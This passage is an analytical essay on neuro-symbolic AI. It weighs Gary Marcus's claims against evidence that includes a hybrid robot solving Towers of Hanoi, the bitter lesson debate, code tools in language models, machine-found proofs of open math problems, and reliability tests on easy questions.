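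Adding symbols can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. Jiayuan Mao, who worked on the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, told Scientific American that a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. With a symbolic program to handle the relations, a tenth as many examples are enough, and a hundredth as many still give 92%. The program already defines "behind" for any two objects, so the network has to learn only what the objects look like.

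### A robot that plays Towers of Hanoi

A symbolic planner can also choose a robot's actions while neural networks control its movements. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared such a hybrid with a large network on a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A simulated robot arm must move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one. It moves one block at a time, can use a middle platform, and must not put a larger block on a smaller one. The puzzle takes at least seven moves with three blocks and at least 15 with four.

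The hybrid learned and played in four steps:

1. It got 50 demonstrations of the arm picking up one block and putting it down somewhere. It never saw a whole game.
2. From these, with labels that people had given to the moves, a solver worked out symbolic rules for what has to be true before each kind of move and what the move changes.
3. A standard planning program used the rules to find a sequence of moves from the starting position to the goal.
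4. One network located the blocks in the camera images, and other small networks moved the arm.

Duggan and colleagues compared it with π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns images and instructions directly into movements. They fine-tuned two copies of π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. One copy received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". A planner gave the other copy the correct next step each time, such as picking up the blue block.

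| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | over 40 hours | almost 40 hours |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

None of the systems had trained on four-block games, but the hybrid completed most of them because its rules apply to any number of blocks. Training the hybrid took about an eightieth of the energy used to fine-tune π0. That comparison leaves out π0's original training, though that training also prepared π0 for many other tasks.

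In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus presented the study as new evidence that such models work on small versions of a puzzle and break down on larger ones. The three-block results suggest a more mundane explanation, that errors in carrying out individual moves add up. π0 alone completed a single move 87% of the time. If each move has that chance independently, even a robot with a perfect plan would complete seven in a row only 0.87⁷, or 38%, of the time. The actual figure was 34%. Many attempts failed early, so the moves weren't really independent, but Duggan and colleagues also attributed most of the failures to clumsy movements rather than moves made in the wrong order.

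Clumsiness alone can't explthe four-block results. The same calculation gives a success rate of 0.87¹⁵, or 12%, which would be about six successes in 50 attempts, but there were none. π0 seemed to be playing the three-block game. It kept heading for the right-hand platform, which is the correct first move with three blocks, but with four the first block has to go to the middle. This is the kind of failure outside the training range that Marcus predicts.

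The copy of π0 that received correct steps made the same mistake, even when its instruction named the middle platform. This is a difficult case for Marcus, because a network that works with a planner is also a hybrid, and this one performed worst of all. The planner didn't help because the network didn't reliably follow the planner's instructions.

The study has other limits. It was done entirely in simulation, and the puzzle is ideal for a planner. Duggan and colleagues left on a default setting in π0's training software that wasn't meant for their kind of data, though they got similar results with it off. They also asked GPT-5 to plan the moves from pictures and a description of the rules. It found the best plan 84% of the time and otherwise gave an invalid one. They didn't combine GPT-5's plans with the hybrid's arm control, which would have shown how much the symbolic planner itself contributed.

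The hybrid learned from few examples without explaining them. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, which discovers symbolic rules from a few demonstrations of each skill. The solver looks for rules that fit the demonstrated moves. It has no theory of why a large block may not go on a small one, and there is nothing to explain, since that is just a rule of the game. The hybrid seems to need few examples because it considers only rules of a narrow form, which is a strong inductive bias but not a domain theory.

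Later studies also found advantages in hybrid systems. *SkipVLA* (2026) describes real robots that use a classical planner to skip some of the large network's steps. Energy use per attempt fell by 52% with one network and 29% with another, compared with about 90% in Duggan and colleagues' simulation. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), fairly small models with symbolic constraints on which actions were possible outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images.

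### The bitter lesson and LeCun's objection

Many AI researchers share at least some of Marcus's doubts. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone could match or surpass human intelligence, and according to Scientific American the vast majority said no.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, disagrees. In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and then lost to general methods that used more computation. Asked about hybrids in 2025, Sutton said that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

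Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed-ended. A Go program never has to deal with a new kind of piece. Common sense is open-ended, and Marcus's example is the Apollo 13 mission, where engineers had to improvise an air filter before the astronauts ran out of air.

The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Sutton recommends learning and search as general methods, and AlphaGo's search through a tree of moves is symbolic. The best chess program, Stockfish, also combines a network with a tree of moves. Sutton's objection is strongest against hand-written knowledge on the scale of Cyc and much weaker against a hybrid like the Hanoi robot, which learned its rules from demonstrations.

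Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. A network learns through many small adjustments, each of which has to improve the result slightly. A logical rule is either satisfied or broken, so a small adjustment usually has no effect on it and doesn't show which direction would help. Logic tensor networks avoid this problem by allowing a statement to be partly true, so that training can raise its truth value from 0.7 to 0.71. A language model that writes Python avoids it differently, because it can learn to write code without sending adjustments back through the interpreter.

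LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning later argued that a network might learn to manipulate symbols by itself. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, answered that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". This is reasonable as a definition, but it weakens much of his practical argument. If networks can learn to use symbols from enough data, developers can keep training larger networks, which Marcus was urging them not to do.

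Marcus had two main reasons for thinking that symbol manipulation, or something that leads to it, has to be built in. The networks he had studied didn't learn it, and infants seemed to have it very early. Both reasons are weaker now, because Llama3-70B developed symbol-like mechanisms from ordinary text and 30 laboratories could not reproduce the infants' syllable result.

### Does a code tool make a model a hybrid?

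In July 2025 Marcus published the essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. The two language models in its title, from OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, could run code. Their success with Python supported Marcus's case because Python is symbolic. Marcus also used Grok 4 to argue that more training has limited benefits. In a New York Times essay that September, *How to Rethink A.I.*, he wrote that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better.

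Critics thought that Marcus was redefining defeat as victory. In a Hacker News discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, the commenter ACCount36 wrote that the essay "looks like a surrender" and said that if a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic AI, the big AI companies have been winning by Marcus's standard since 2022. A commenter in another thread, posted by NotInOurNames, objected that this was neither quiet nor accidental, since OpenAI had announced its code-writing model Codex with great publicity in 2021. The commenter added that everyone knows some logic problems need a search, and that it makes sense for a language model to hand them to a program built for searching.

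The critics have a point about the definition, which is so wide that almost any successful system will confirm the theory. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out five categories of hybrid proposed by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. One covers systems that take in and put out symbols but do all the processing in a neural network, which describes every language model. Belle and Marcus find the protein-folding program AlphaFold "very much in the spirit" of the approach because its designers built in constraints from geometry. They also mention, but set aside, the debate over whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

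Marcus already held the moderate position in his 2020 paper, where he wrote that nothing requires researchers to abandon deep learning and counted Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids. His pessimism about plain language models has aged badly. He compared waiting for reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text to "waiting for a miracle", and said that time spent on improving models like GPT-2 might be better spent elsewhere, but the models that now write and run programs are descendants of GPT-2.

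A more substantive claim is that a symbolic part makes the same model more reliable, which researchers can test by removing that part. The results so far are mixed. In *NewtonBench*, Python helped GPT-4.1 but made GPT-5-mini worse. In *The Flip Test*, writing programs to measure the pictures removed nearly half of Gemini 4 Argon's errors on real-world scenes, but the model had already solved most of the pairs without the programs.

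Marcus makes his boldest claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which places a language model inside a conventional program that controls what it does next. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes the core of that program as largely one big if-then statement with 486 branch points, and says that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. His description can't establish that, because the same 486 branches would not produce working software with GPT-2 in place of Claude. Improvements in the language model must have mattered a great deal too. To divide the credit, someone would have to test old and new models in the same program, and then the new model without it.

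In the article about the Hanoi robot, Marcus concedes that the robot's hybrid system is built for one purpose, that Claude Code still makes many mistakes, and that the neuro-symbolic approach is only a starting point.

### Solving open problems and failing easy ones

Much harder tests came in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, and that a researcher who had worked on the problem for years said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that day. The model that produced them was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.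 The Xena Project (November 2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with machine-checkable proof code.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that networks can only interpolate between familiar examples. The model could not have learned a solution to the Unique Games Conjecture from its training data, because nobody had one. A defender of Marcus could say that the training data contained the individual techniques and only their combination was new. That may be true, but most human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways.

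What the manuscripts show about symbols depends on how the symbols were used. For the papers with proof code, Lean, a symbolic proof checker, lets a reader trust the result without trusting the network. This supports Belle and Marcus's point about guarantees. Proof checkers are designed to catch errors like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts the day after the release (Retraction Watch, October 2026).

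But checking a proof is different from finding one, and more than half of the papers had no proof code. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) had presented Google DeepMind's mathematical systems as the model for the future. One of them, AlphaProof, uses Lean while searching for a proof. If the 2026 model found its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and the Lean code came afterward, the neural network made the discovery and the symbolic tools only verified it. If it tested its steps in Lean or Python along the way, those tools also contributed to the discovery. The number of papers with proof code doesn't show which happened, but an experiment giving the same model the same problems with and without those tools could.

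Mathematics is also a favorable subject for AI, because a proof either works or doesn't. No number of proved theorems would resolve Marcus's worry about open-ended common sense. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested something closer to that worry, with 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

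The models' mistakes were scattered across different questions from one attempt to the next. If the models had been unable to answer certain questions, they would have missed the same ones each time, and the stricter score would have stayed near 97%. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt gets all five right 86% of the time. In his 2020 paper, Marcus calls this sort of ability "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. The result supports the claim that networks are still unreliable, even on easy questions. It doesn't show that they get worse with distance from their training data, because a small random error rate would produce the same drop.

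The exam gives less support to Marcus's remedy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. In most of the hybrids Marcus recommends, the neural network handles perception, and a symbolic reasoner that receives a wrong description of a picture will reach a wrong answer even if its logic is valid. Symbols can still help sometimes, as they did when Gemini 4 Argon wrote programs to measure its pictures, but better perception would probably remove more of these errors than better logic.

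Before these results came out, in a post on X that circulated in July 2026, Marcus denied that he saw AI labs' current use of symbolic tools as a failure, and pointed back to the essays on o3 and Claude Code. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he said human-level general intelligence still requires better models of the world, reasoning about time and space, and a way to get structured representations from raw data. He thought these would take at least a decade.

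The 2020 paper contains a fairer test of the theory than a count of tools. Marcus wrote that if a successful network turned out to have parts that correspond to variables and operations on them, it would be a victory for symbols as well as for networks, whatever its designers had intended, and that if it had no such parts, it would be a defeat for symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for such parts in Llama3-70B as it handled simple patterns, and found something like variables. Examining the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture in the same way, while it worked without Lean or Python, could produce evidence against Marcus, which a list of successful hybrids cannot do.
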